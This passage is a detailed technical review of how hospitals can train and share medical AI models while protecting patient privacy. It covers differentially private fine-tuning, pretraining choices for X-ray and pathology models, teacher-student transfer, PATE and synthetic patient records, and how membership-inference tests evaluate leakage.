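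The model initialized from MIMIC-CXR and fine-tuned with LoRA at epsilon 1 scored 92.5 on VinDr-CXR and 81.0 on CheXpert. The same model with full fine-tuning and no privacy protection scored 1.8 and 2.5 points higher.

### Protecting the pretraining patients

MIMIC-CXR is less public than ImageNet because it contains X-rays of emergency patients in Boston, and only credentialed users may download it. A hospital in Hanoi that started from weights trained on MIMIC-CXR could protect its own patients at epsilon 1, but the Boston patients would have no guarantee, and attackers have had some success identifying which X-rays were used to train open models. The 15.3-point lead therefore comes from using other hospitals' patient data instead of photographs.

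Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues addressed this with a fifth set of starting weights, which they pretrained on the same Boston X-rays with DP-SGD. Private pretraining lowered scores by about 5 points at every privacy budget, and by 2.7 points when the fine-tuning was not private. At epsilon 1, the privately pretrained weights still scored 4.0 points higher than DINOv3 and 10.4 points higher than ImageNet. They beat DINOv3 in 18 of the 20 private combinations of dataset and privacy budget, and trailed it by 0.3 points or less in the other two, UKA-CXR at epsilon 6 and 9.

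When fine-tuning was not private, DINOv3 did better on all five collections, by 1.3 points on average. A hospital that doesn't plan to fine-tune privately would therefore get better accuracy than the privately pretrained weights offer by using free weights pretrained on photographs, which involve no patients.

The formal privacy guarantee for the Boston patients is also weak. The pretraining had an epsilon of 7.93, so an attacker who starts at even odds could in theory become 99.96% certain that an X-ray was in the training data. The guarantee covers each X-ray separately, so it is weaker still for a patient who had several. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that developers of open medical models release weights pretrained this way for hospitals to fine-tune privately. This seems sensible, but it would be more convincing with a smaller epsilon that covered all of a patient's X-rays together.

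### New hospitals and older patients

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested on each collection after training only on the other four. At epsilon 1, models that started from the four sets of pretrained weights scored 3.9 to 6.6 points lower than when they had trained on X-rays from the test collection. The model that started from MIMIC-CXR weights still scored highest on four of the five collections.

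On UKA-CXR, pretraining on MIMIC-CXR scored 66.2, below ImageNet at 67.4 but above DINOv3 at 61.7. Most UKA-CXR images come from intensive care, while the MIMIC-CXR patients had come to an emergency department. The labels also differ. Radiologists at the German hospital labelled its X-rays using a structured form, while most of the other collections were labelled by software that read the reports. The researchers suspect that pretraining on X-rays helps most when the images resemble those of the hospital that will use the model.

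Without privacy constraints, the choice of starting point made little difference at a new hospital. Models built from the four pretrained starting points averaged between 78.5 and 80.3, and those pretrained on MIMIC-CXR scored highest on only three of the five collections.

The researchers also compared patients by sex and by age (under 40, 40 to 69, and 70 or over). At epsilon 1, the average gap between the best and worst age groups was 3.6 to 7.2 points, depending on the pretraining, while the gap between men and women was 0.5 to 1.9 points. The oldest group had the lowest score in 20 of 25 cases. Private training lowered the score of the worst-served group by 17.7 points with ImageNet pretraining and 15.6 with DINOv3, but only 5.9 with ordinary MIMIC-CXR pretraining.

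A small gap in scores between groups can be misleading. Models that started from random weights had the smallest age gap, 3.6 points, because they were close to useless for everyone. The researchers recommend reporting the worst group's score alongside the gap. They could not compare racial groups because their lists of X-rays did not record race.

### RAD-DINO with and without private X-rays

The Boston comparison shows what patient data adds to photographs, but not what private X-rays add to public ones. RAD-DINO could help to answer this, since versions of it have been trained with and without private images. The version in Pérez-García and colleagues' paper was trained on about 838,000 images, including some from a private US collection. The version that anyone can download was trained on 882,775 images from five public datasets, according to Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO*. Microsoft's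 *Model card for RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2* describes a later version trained on the same five datasets plus 521,608 private images.

Neither model card gives any scores. Testing the two downloadable versions directly would not answer the question either, because Microsoft trained the later one for 105,000 steps and released the other at step 35,000.

In a related test, Pérez-García and colleagues trained a control version on 197,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR alone and connected each version to a language model that wrote radiology reports. They scored the reports on whether the right findings were mentioned, using F1 out of 100. On MIMIC-CXR patients, the full version scored 31.9, the control 31.5, and DINOv2 without any X-ray training 18.6. On X-rays from Indiana University, the scores were 25.5, 23.8 and 12.3, respectively. The margins of error for the full version and the control overlapped on both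 tests.

Boston's X-rays alone therefore provided most of the benefit, and another 640,000 images added little. Some of those extra images were public, so the private ones may have added even less. The Boston result favours the control because it had trained on X-rays from the same hospital, but the Indiana result does not have this problem.

Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, came closer to testing private data. They continued pretraining the public RAD-DINO on up to 3.5 million X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. They did the same with MedImageInsight, another Microsoft model, which learns from images paired with reports or labels. They then trained classifiers on the frozen models. The table gives the average AUPRC, out of 100, on Mayo patients and on VinDr-CXR.

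| Model | Mayo, public weights | Mayo, after Mayo training | VinDr-CXR, public weights | VinDr-CXR, after Mayo training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 49.6 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| MedImageInsight | 50.3 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 58.9 |

Further training on four times as many X-rays as it was first trained on improved RAD-DINO by less than a point on images from Mayo and made it worse on VinDr-CXR, a dataset from Vietnam. Ilse and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of what it had learned from more varied hospitals. The public version may also have had an unfair advantage on VinDr-CXR, because Microsoft chose which checkpoint to release by its scores on validation images from the RAD-DINO paper's test datasets, which included VinDr-CXR. MedImageInsight, previously trained on only about 500,000 chest X-rays, improved on images from both places.

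The private X-rays helped much more with tubes. On a public dataset, Ilse and colleagues measured error as the largest distance between the model's outline of a tube and the true outline. After training on the Mayo images, RAD-DINO's average error fell from 21.4 to 13.1 for breathing tubes and from 38.9 to 24.8 for feeding tubes. Almost a quarter of the Mayo examinations showed at least one tube or line.

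A hospital may not need millions of images to improve on public weights for its own patients. At Mayo, MedImageInsight detected rib fractures better than its public version after further training on 30,000 of Mayo's X-rays, and RAD-DINO did so after 100,000. The privacy problem remains, because the improved weights were trained on the hospital's own patient images.

Published scores for public chest models also need to be checked for overlap between the training and test data. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that 114,625 of its 125,992 chest test images, or 91%, were on the list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO. The researchers repeated their analysis excluding both RAD-DINO and another model with the same problem. Although RAD-DINO was pretrained without labels, the overlap could still make its scores higher than they would be at a new hospital.

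### Pathology slides

Public images have come closest to replacing private ones in pathology. The main public source is The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a research programme that collected tumour tissue from many hospitals and made the slides public. Karasikov and colleagues trained Midnight, the model in their comparison, on 12,000 of these slides. In *OpenMidnight*, Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026) built an open version with the same slides for about $800 of computing, roughly a 34th of what the original cost.

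Grandhi and colleagues compared it with models trained on up to 3.1 million slides. The table gives average scores, out of 100, on 16 classification datasets and four datasets where the model must mark regions of tissue. In the few-label column, the classifiers had only 16 labelled images per category.

| Model | Slides | Source | All labels | Few labels | Marking regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
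| UNI2-H | 350,000 | Private | 85.7 | 79.8 | 69.2 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | TCGA and three other named collections | 85.4 | 79.4 | 68.2 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 12,000 | TCGA | 85.2 | 74.0 | 69.7 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | Private | 84.7 | 74.0 | 68.9 |
| Midnight | 12,000 | TCGA | 84.7 | 71.5 | 68.0 |
| H-Optimus-0 | Over 500,000 | Private | 83.8 | 76.2 | 64.6 |
| GigaPath | 171,000 | Private | 83.6 | 75.9 | 67.1 |
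| DINOv3-L | None | Web photographs | 77.9 | 61.8 | 61.6 |

With all the labels, OpenMidnight trailed the best private model by 0.5 points and had the highest score for marking regions. With 16 labelled images per category, it trailed by 5.8 points. Training on photographs gave much worse results than training on any of the slide collections, and the gap was again wider with few labels.

Karasikov and colleagues' results suggest that private slides can help when labels are few. They trained a second Midnight model in the same way on the TCGA slides plus 80,000 private slides from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The average score over all their tests rose only from 0.763 to 0.767. But on a breast cancer task with 20 labelled images, the score rose from 0.803 to 0.882. With the full set of labels for that task, it rose from 0.931 to 0.948. A hospital studying a rare cancer is more likely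 to have few labelled images.

More public slides might work as well as a private archive. GenBio-PathFM nearly matched UNI2-H on few labels without a private archive, and Virchow2, with the most slides, did no better than OpenMidnight. But when Karasikov and colleagues trained a smaller model with an additional 25,000 slides from one public collection or 7,200 from another, its average score fell slightly. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) describes an independent benchmark in which larger and more varied collections generally helped and the differences between models grew when only 75 to 300 patients were available for a task.

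The two groups that found public slides nearly as good as private ones had both built models on public slides, and they chose the tests. Three of the 16 classification datasets in Grandhi and colleagues' comparison appear from their names to come from TCGA. This probably didn't determine the result, because OpenMidnight scored lower than Virchow2 on those three, averaging 78.1 against 79.6.

Training methods may matter as much as the slides. The training code for Grandhi and colleagues' first version of OpenMidnight contained a sign error, and that version scored 43.6 with few labels. The corrected version, which also had a shorter training schedule and other changes, scored 74.0 after training on the same slides. Comparisons between models from different laboratories therefore can't separate the effect of private data from that of training methods.

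Grandhi and colleagues also found that training on a quarter of the TCGA slides gave almost the same average score as training on all of them, 0.807 compared with 0.815. Starting from DINOv2 weights, which were trained on photographs, helped less as training went on. Before any slide training, the DINOv2 weights scored 0.74 and random weights 0.37, but by the end the scores were 0.80 and 0.78.

### When a public corpus is enough

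A hospital with tens of thousands of labelled X-rays and no need for privacy noise can start from a model pretrained on photographs. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' tests, doing so with DINOv3 lowered scores by half a point or less on the three collections with the most training images. In pathology, TCGA is enough for common tasks with plenty of labels. Under strict privacy constraints, or with only a few labelled images per diagnosis, a hospital should look for a model pretrained on the same kind of image and check what its training images covered.

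Grandhi and colleagues tested the effect of organ coverage by removing the breast slides, about a tenth of the total, from the TCGA collection. The average score on breast tasks fell from 0.845 to 0.824, while scores on other tissues hardly changed. Most of the loss came from one breast tumour test, where the score fell from about 0.95 to 0.87. Scores on two other breast tests changed little, so a model can sometimes make up for a missing organ with what it learned from others.

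A medical model can also be too specialised. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) reports that DINOv2, which had no medical training, beat RAD-DINO on X-rays of several body parts, although RAD-DINO was the best model at detecting collapsed lungs. On a set of bone X-rays, DINOv2 also beat the paper's own models, one of which was trained on 1.15 million X-rays. For a fracture clinic, a model pretrained only on DINOv2's 142 million photographs may be a better starting point than one trained further on chest X-rays.

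Retinal images are harder to replace because fewer are public. Mokhtari and colleagues note that most public collections of retinal photographs have fewer than 100 images, too few for private training. They used EyePACS, the most popular collection of a usable size, and ImageNet pretraining improved their results on it considerably. Their pretrained networks had all learned from everyday images, so the study does not measure how much retina-specific pretraining would add. A clinic choosing between a general and a retina-specific model would need to test both on its own patients, preferably with the small number of labelled images it expects to have.

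## Shareable models trained on relabelled public records or synthetic records

A hospital can train a model on its own records, keep that model private, and use it to make training data for a model that it can share. In teacher-student training, the private model (the teacher) labels public records, and the shareable model (the student) learns from them. In synthetic data generation, the private model writes synthetic patient records, and the shareable model learns from those. The shareable model never trains on the hospital's own records, but information about the hospital's patients can still reach it through the labels or the synthetic records.

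### A teacher and a student at two cancer centres

Outside clinical trials, doctors usually record whether a cancer has grown or shrunk only in free text. Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024), in *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, trained models at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston to extract this information, then tested them at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. They worked in five steps:

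1. Annotators marked up 37,274 imaging reports and 39,191 oncologists' notes from Dana-Farber by hand. For each report they recorded ten outcomes: whether cancer was present, whether it had worsened, whether it had responded to treatment, and whether it had spread to each of seven parts of the body. For each note they recorded only presence, worsening and response.
2. The researchers fine-tuned one teacher on the reports and another on the notes, using 80% of the patients and keeping the rest for tuning and testing.
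3. They ran the teachers on MIMIC-IV documents that mentioned cancer, 217,642 imaging reports and 141,377 discharge summaries. The teachers gave the log-odds of every outcome for every document.
4. They trained students to reproduce those numbers from the MIMIC text. The students had the same design as the teachers but started again from public weights.
5. They sent the students' weights to Memorial Sloan Kettering, which ran them on 24,472 reports and 40,701 notes from its own patients.

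Log-odds give the student model more information than yes-or-no labels. If the teacher estimates a 95% chance of worsening for one report and 55% for another, the log-odds are 2.94 and 0.20. Both reports would get the same yes-or-no label, so the student would not learn that the teacher was less certain about the second.

The students scored an AUROC above 0.90 on every outcome at both hospitals, as did the teachers at Dana-Farber. The student that read imaging reports also closely matched its teacher on F1. On worsening and response, the student that read oncologists' notes transferred to New York slightly less well than the one that read imaging reports. Kehl and colleagues suggest that hospitals write imaging reports more uniformly than oncologists' notes, and that MIMIC's discharge summaries are a poor match for those notes.

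### Whether the private teacher was necessary

A free general model could have labelled the MIMIC documents without any Dana-Farber records. To test this alternative, Kehl and colleagues prompted Llama-3-70B to label 20,000 imaging reports and 20,000 discharge summaries, and trained student models on its labels. On Dana-Farber's oncologist notes, the student trained on Llama's labels scored an AUROC of 0.48 for the presence of cancer, 0.86 for worsening and 0.83 for response. The Llama-trained student for imaging reports also did worse than the one with a Dana-Farber teacher, especially on the presence of cancer.

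A score of 0.48 is no better than guessing. The labels were probably faulty, since whether a patient has cancer is one of the easier things to find in a note. Llama also gave yes-or-no labels instead of log-odds, which put its student models at a disadvantage. General models have become much better at reading records since 2024, so a current one might make a good teacher model for this task.

Survival is harder for a general model to predict, because the useful labels are the dates on which a hospital's own patients died. Kehl and colleagues trained another teacher model to predict survival from a single imaging report and evaluated it with the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who died sooner. As with AUROC, 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

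Suppose one patient died after 4 months, another died after 10, and a third was alive when doctors last saw them at 6 months. The patient who died at 4 months forms a comparable pair with each of the others, who both lived longer. The other two can't be compared because nobody knows whether the third patient lived past 10 months. If the model gives the highest risk to the patient who died at 4 months, it ranks both pairs correctly and its c-index is 1.0.

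The survival teacher had a c-index of 0.76 at Dana-Farber. A student trained on the teacher's risk scores for the MIMIC reports, without any Dana-Farber reports or dates of death, also had a c-index of 0.76 at both Dana-Farber and Memorial Sloan Kettering.

Both hospitals are large academic cancer centres, and Kehl and colleagues did not test the models in community practices. The student models' training data also came from patients at another Boston hospital. Under PhysioNet's guidelines on models derived from MIMIC, teacher-student training with MIMIC does not by itself produce a model that anyone may download.

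### What can pass through the labels

The teacher for imaging reports produced about 2.2 million numbers to train its student, ten for each of 217,642 documents. None was text, so the student had no Dana-Farber sentences to copy. But the numbers depend on the teacher's weights, which depend on the patients in its training data, and the method does not limit how much one patient can affect the numbers.

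Kehl and colleagues tried to measure the leakage with membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data. They deliberately overfitted a teacher to 100 notes and added 100 notes it had not trained on. They trained a simple attack program on 120 of the 200 notes, using the correct labels and the teacher's outputs, and tested it on the other 80. The attack's AUROC was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82). When they repeated the attack on a student of this teacher, the AUROC was 0.55 (0.43 to 0.66).

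The comparison proves little because the student had failed to learn. It gave the same output values for every note, so it couldn't reveal who was in the training data or who has cancer. The result would mean more if the researchers had attacked the working student they sent to New York. The attack on the teacher does show that a model that outputs only three numbers per note can leak membership if it is badly overfitted.

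The risk probably also depends on the task, since a label such as "worsening" does not include the patient's identity. Kehl and colleagues warn that a teacher model that predicts text could pass on much more patient information, because the next word in a note may be a name.

### Voting teachers with a privacy guarantee

Kehl and colleagues propose adding a formal privacy guarantee with Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method introduced in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). The hospital divides its patients into many separate groups and trains one teacher model on each. The teachers vote on a label for every public record. A program adds random noise to the vote counts and releases only the label with the highest noisy count, and the student model learns from these labels.

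The guarantee holds because each patient is in only one group and so can change only one vote. Suppose a hospital divides 50,000 patients among 250 teachers, and 240 of them vote that a public X-ray shows pneumonia while 10 vote that it does not. Without one of the patients, the count could be 239 to 11. If the noise added to each count averages 20 votes, pneumonia wins almost every time in both cases. If the vote is 126 to 124, removing a patient could turn it into a tie, but the noise makes the result nearly random either way. An outsider who sees the label therefore learns very little about whether the patient's record was used.

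Each released label uses up some of the privacy budget. If the noise in this example comes from the Laplace distribution, a standard choice, each label uses an epsilon of at most 0.1. By simple addition, the total for 100 labels is at most 10, which is already too high for a meaningful guarantee. The same calculation for labelling Kehl and colleagues' 217,642 reports for ten outcomes gives a bound of more than 200,000. The actual privacy loss is much lower when the teachers mostly agree, and developers can calculate a tighter bound, but PATE can still release only a few labels. The student learns from a fixed number of them and uses the remaining public records without labels.

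*Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022) describes a later version that uses less of the privacy budget by having the teachers answer only when they strongly agree. The program also adds noise to the agreement check, because a refusal to answer could reveal private information.

The hospital must keep the teachers secret. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) points out that the vote protects patients only from people who see the labels, but each teacher's weights come straight from patient records. The hospital must also divide its data by patient rather than by note, because otherwise one patient's notes could be in a dozen groups and change a dozen teachers' votes.

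Dividing the data also makes each teacher weaker. In the example, each teacher has only 200 patients, and a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 would be missing from most teachers' data. Kehl and colleagues suggest training the teachers at different hospitals, which would let each teacher use a whole hospital's records. But noise large enough to hide one vote among 250 would outweigh the votes of ten hospitals with one teacher each, so every hospital would still have to train many teachers.

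PATE needs suitable public records, and *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) notes that it can't work as designed without at least a few. PATE also doesn't protect the people in those records. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* cites a finding that PATE is more accurate than DP-SGD at the same privacy budget. The experiments in *DP-SGD vs PATE* used images of handwritten digits and house numbers, which are much easier to classify than an oncologist's notes.

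### Sharing part of a model

In *Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Transfer through Partial Parameter Sharing*, Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) gave the student some of the teacher's weights, whereas Kehl and colleagues' students received none. Their teacher was a 12-layer BERT model fine-tuned on 4,633 examples from hospital notes to judge how a treatment plan relates to the doctor's assessment of the patient. They copied up to six alternate layers into a student, froze them, and trained the rest of the student on the teacher's labels for 11,232 sentence pairs from another medical task.

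The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. They also attacked each model by trying to distinguish 100 real training examples from 100 copies with some medical terms swapped.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 76.9 | 67.4% |
| Student with six of the teacher's layers | 59.3 | 56.9% |
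| Student with three of the teacher's layers | 39.0 | 54.7% |
| Student with none of the teacher's layers | 27.1 | 56.4% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 11.2 | 50.0% |

Sharing half of the layers more than doubled the student's score without making the attack noticeably more accurate. Youssef and colleagues call this sharing harmless, but 200 examples and one attack are too little evidence for that conclusion. Their attack used only the output of the student's last layer, but someone who has the weights can examine the copied layers directly. Those layers come unchanged from a model trained on patient notes, and there is no proven limit on what they contain.

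The student with no shared layers did far worse than Kehl and colleagues' students, probably because its training material was less suitable. The sentence pairs came from a different task and were much shorter than the notes, and the teacher gave only its top answer for each. Kehl and colleagues had about 20 times as many texts, which were imaging reports like the private ones. Youssef and colleagues took both their datasets from MIMIC-III, so a hospital that used public text from elsewhere might get even less from this method.

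A hospital can also train models on fragments of its notes. Ignashina and Ive (2024, *Safe Training with Sensitive In-domain Data*) extracted phrases of two to four words from MIMIC-III discharge summaries and combined phrases from different notes into new training examples. Models trained on these fragments to detect two heart and blood pressure diagnoses scored only about 0.04 lower in F1 than models trained on full notes. But a language model trained on the fragments predicted the next word correctly 12% of the time, compared with 46% for one trained on full notes. The fragments contained far fewer place names than the notes, but names of people fell only from 0.45% to 0.37% of all words. Ignashina and Ive say that the method does not guarantee privacy.

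### Delphi-2M's artificial patients

A generator does not need anyone else's records. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, used Delphi-2M, the disease-history model that they also ran on Danish records, to invent patients. They had trained it on 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict which diagnosis would come next and when. To create an artificial life, a program follows these steps:

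1. It starts at birth and assigns a sex at random.
2. Delphi-2M gives a daily rate, λ, for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death.
3. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each event and calculates a waiting time of −ln(u)/λ days.
4. The event with the shortest waiting time happens, and the program adds it to the history at the new age.
5. It returns to step 2 with the longer history, and stops at death or at about age 80.

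Suppose an elderly patient has a daily rate of 0.001 for a chest infection and 0.0002 for a heart attack. If the random numbers are 0.5 and 0.9, the waiting times are 693 days and 527 days, so the heart attack comes first even though its rate is lower. The rates are then recalculated to take the heart attack into account.

Shmatko and colleagues generated 400,000 such histories and trained a copy of Delphi-2M only on these, with the same settings. The copy's average AUROC across diseases was 0.74 on real UK Biobank participants whose data neither model had trained on. The paper reports this as three percentage points below the original, but it also reports the original's average as about 0.76, which is a difference of two. Rounding may explain the mismatch. On either figure, the copy kept about nine-tenths of the original's advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

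This is strong evidence that the artificial histories preserve the patterns that Delphi-2M had learned, but they can also preserve its errors. UK Biobank recruited volunteers who were mostly between 40 and 70, so its data include no deaths before recruitment. For diseases that only hospitals record, Delphi-2M also predicts on average ten times the rate in people who already have other hospital records as in people who have none, partly because some participants' hospital data are missing. A model trained on Delphi-2M's output would probably reproduce such biases, and the new model's developers could not check for them against the real data.

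Shmatko and colleagues checked privacy by comparing the artificial histories with the training data, and found them no more similar to it than the histories of real participants outside the training set. Delphi-2M is also small, with 2.2 million weights, or between five and six per training participant. Both facts make large-scale copying unlikely, but a check on overall similarity could still miss copying of a few people's unusual histories.

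### What outsiders can get from Delphi-2M

Anyone can download Delphi-2M's code, but The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records* reports that UK Biobank's access rules restrict the model itself. Tomas Fitzgerald, one of its developers, told Borfitz (2025) in *GPT Model Could Serve as 'Early Warning System' of Disease Risk* that researchers can apply for the weights through UK Biobank. He said the restriction was meant to protect privacy, although he found it "difficult to imagine" anyone being identified.

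UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* explains why a generative model faces stricter terms than an ordinary classifier. Researchers who train a model on participants' data must return its weights to UK Biobank and may also share the model with others. But if the model could produce data equivalent to individual participants' records, even synthetic data, UK Biobank treats sharing it as giving direct access to the data and forbids it. This rule counts against releasing Delphi-2M, which can generate synthetic patient records.

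The developers published a small set of synthetic histories. Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease*, used it to train a version that runs in a web browser, so users' medical histories never leave their devices. They had only 7,144 synthetic patients, compared with 400,000 for Shmatko and colleagues' copy, and say that their version does not match the full model. Outsiders therefore can't use the public files to rebuild the model that scored 0.74.

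### Synthetic notes

Asclepius, a language model for clinical notes, avoids this problem because it was trained on artificial discharge summaries, which its developers generated with a ChatGPT model from anonymised case reports in medical journals. They trained versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. To check what was lost by using artificial notes, they also trained counterparts, called Asclepius-R, on 57,000 real MIMIC-III discharge summaries (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Asclepius-R*).

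GPT-4 and medical professionals compared the models trained on synthetic and real notes by testing both on real clinical notes, and the developers concluded that synthetic notes can be a viable substitute for real ones. The eight training tasks included expanding abbreviations, summarising and answering questions about a note. In earlier comparisons, public text worked almost as well as hospital text for tasks like these, so the result may not extend to predicting readmissions. GPT-3.5 also wrote the training questions and answers for the model built on real notes, which may have made the two models more alike.

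Anyone can download Asclepius, but only credentialed PhysioNet users who sign the data use agreement can download Asclepius-R. Asclepius is easier to share because its source was already public. An artificial note based on an unpublished hospital record would not have the same advantage.

*A Study of Generative Large Language Model for Medical Research and Healthcare* (2023) describes GatorTronS, a model trained on 5 billion words of artificial clinical text. It matched or beat GatorTron, a model of the same design and size trained on 90 billion words of real text, on five tasks. But the model that wrote the artificial text had trained on real University of Florida notes and could have repeated parts of them. The result is also weak evidence that small hospitals could do the same, because they do not have enough notes to train such a generator.

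*Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) proposed generating discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and measured their usefulness and privacy. Newer projects vary in how much they rely on real patients. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) comes with a public dataset, generated from scratch, of 70 invented patients, each with 20 to 50 linked notes covering a hospital stay. The dataset is large enough to test a summarising tool but far too small for pretraining.

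*ASCRIBE* (2026) describes a Thai system that writes notes from doctor-patient conversations. Its developers trained it on synthetic conversations based on doctors' notes, and it performed competitively without any additional real conversations. They acknowledge that the data are "not fully synthetic" and say they re-summarised the conversations to prevent leaks. Simply mixing real and synthetic conversations gave inconsistent improvements.

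Synthetic notes can also be too tidy. Lee, Park and colleagues argue in *Generation of Bilingual Synthetic Clinical Notes for Realistic Data Augmentation* (2026) that existing methods tend to get the medical meaning right but do not reproduce the style and structure of real notes well enough. A model trained on synthetic notes may struggle with the abbreviations and incomplete sentences that doctors write.

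### Whether synthetic records are private

Synthetic records can still expose real patients, because a generator that overfits can reproduce their details, just as a language model can copy passages from notes. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites a study in which membership inference succeeded with high accuracy on synthetic health data, even when the generator was designed to protect privacy.

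Many developers check for this by measuring the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one, and treat a large distance as a sign of safety. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of privacy experts to vote on this and other practices over three rounds. The panel agreed that developers should not report privacy using such similarity scores alone.

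These scores can mislead. In an invented example, a hospital's records have 40 fields, and one patient is a 34-year-old woman from a small town with a rare muscle disease and HIV. The generator produces a record with her age, sex, town and both diagnoses, but different values in the other 35 fields. The record is far from hers by most distance measures, yet a neighbour who knows about the muscle disease could learn about the HIV. Another artificial record might match a real patient in all 40 fields but reveal almost nothing, because he is a healthy man with ordinary test results.

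The panel preferred tests that imitate an attacker. The developer decides which facts an attacker might know, such as age, sex and town, then uses them with the artificial records to guess a sensitive fact about real patients, both those in the generator's training data and similar patients outside it. If the guesses are right for 30% of the training patients and 28% of the others, almost all of the success comes from general medical patterns. If the figures are 60% and 28%, the generator has probably revealed something about individual training patients.

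Pilgram and colleagues recommend running the test on every record, because developers can't reliably guess in advance which patients are most exposed. A patient with a rare combination of age and town may have a very common diagnosis, so an attacker who found that patient's record would learn little from it. Assuming an attacker who knows every field can also underestimate the worst-case risk. In the researchers' simulation, the estimated risk of membership inference fell on average as they added fields.

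Developers can also train the generator with differential privacy, so that the guarantee covers all the records it produces. PATE-GAN, for example, builds PATE's guarantee into a generator. But the panel agreed that epsilon does not adequately measure the risk unless it is close to zero, and that developers should run the same attacks on these datasets as on any others.

Many researchers do not test privacy. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, a systematic review of methods for generating records that follow patients over time, found that only 19 studies (53%) addressed privacy risks in the data. More than half of those looked at whether an attacker could tell who was in the training data.

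The advice to developers also conflicts. *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients*, which urges drug regulators to accept artificial patients as evidence, still recommends measuring distance to the closest record, along with testing membership and attribute attacks. It mentions a possible threshold of disclosure risk below 9%, which Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency have suggested for certain uses. Pilgram and colleagues' panel could not agree on a threshold for membership attacks.

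*Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* concludes that there is no reliable way to tell whether a synthetic dataset differs enough from its source to count as anonymous, which leaves its status unclear under both the GDPR and HIPAA. A hospital that trains a generator on its own patients should therefore expect to justify releasing the synthetic records with results from privacy attacks, as it would for model weights. It can avoid most of this work by generating the records from published cases, if those resemble the patients it wants to model closely enough.
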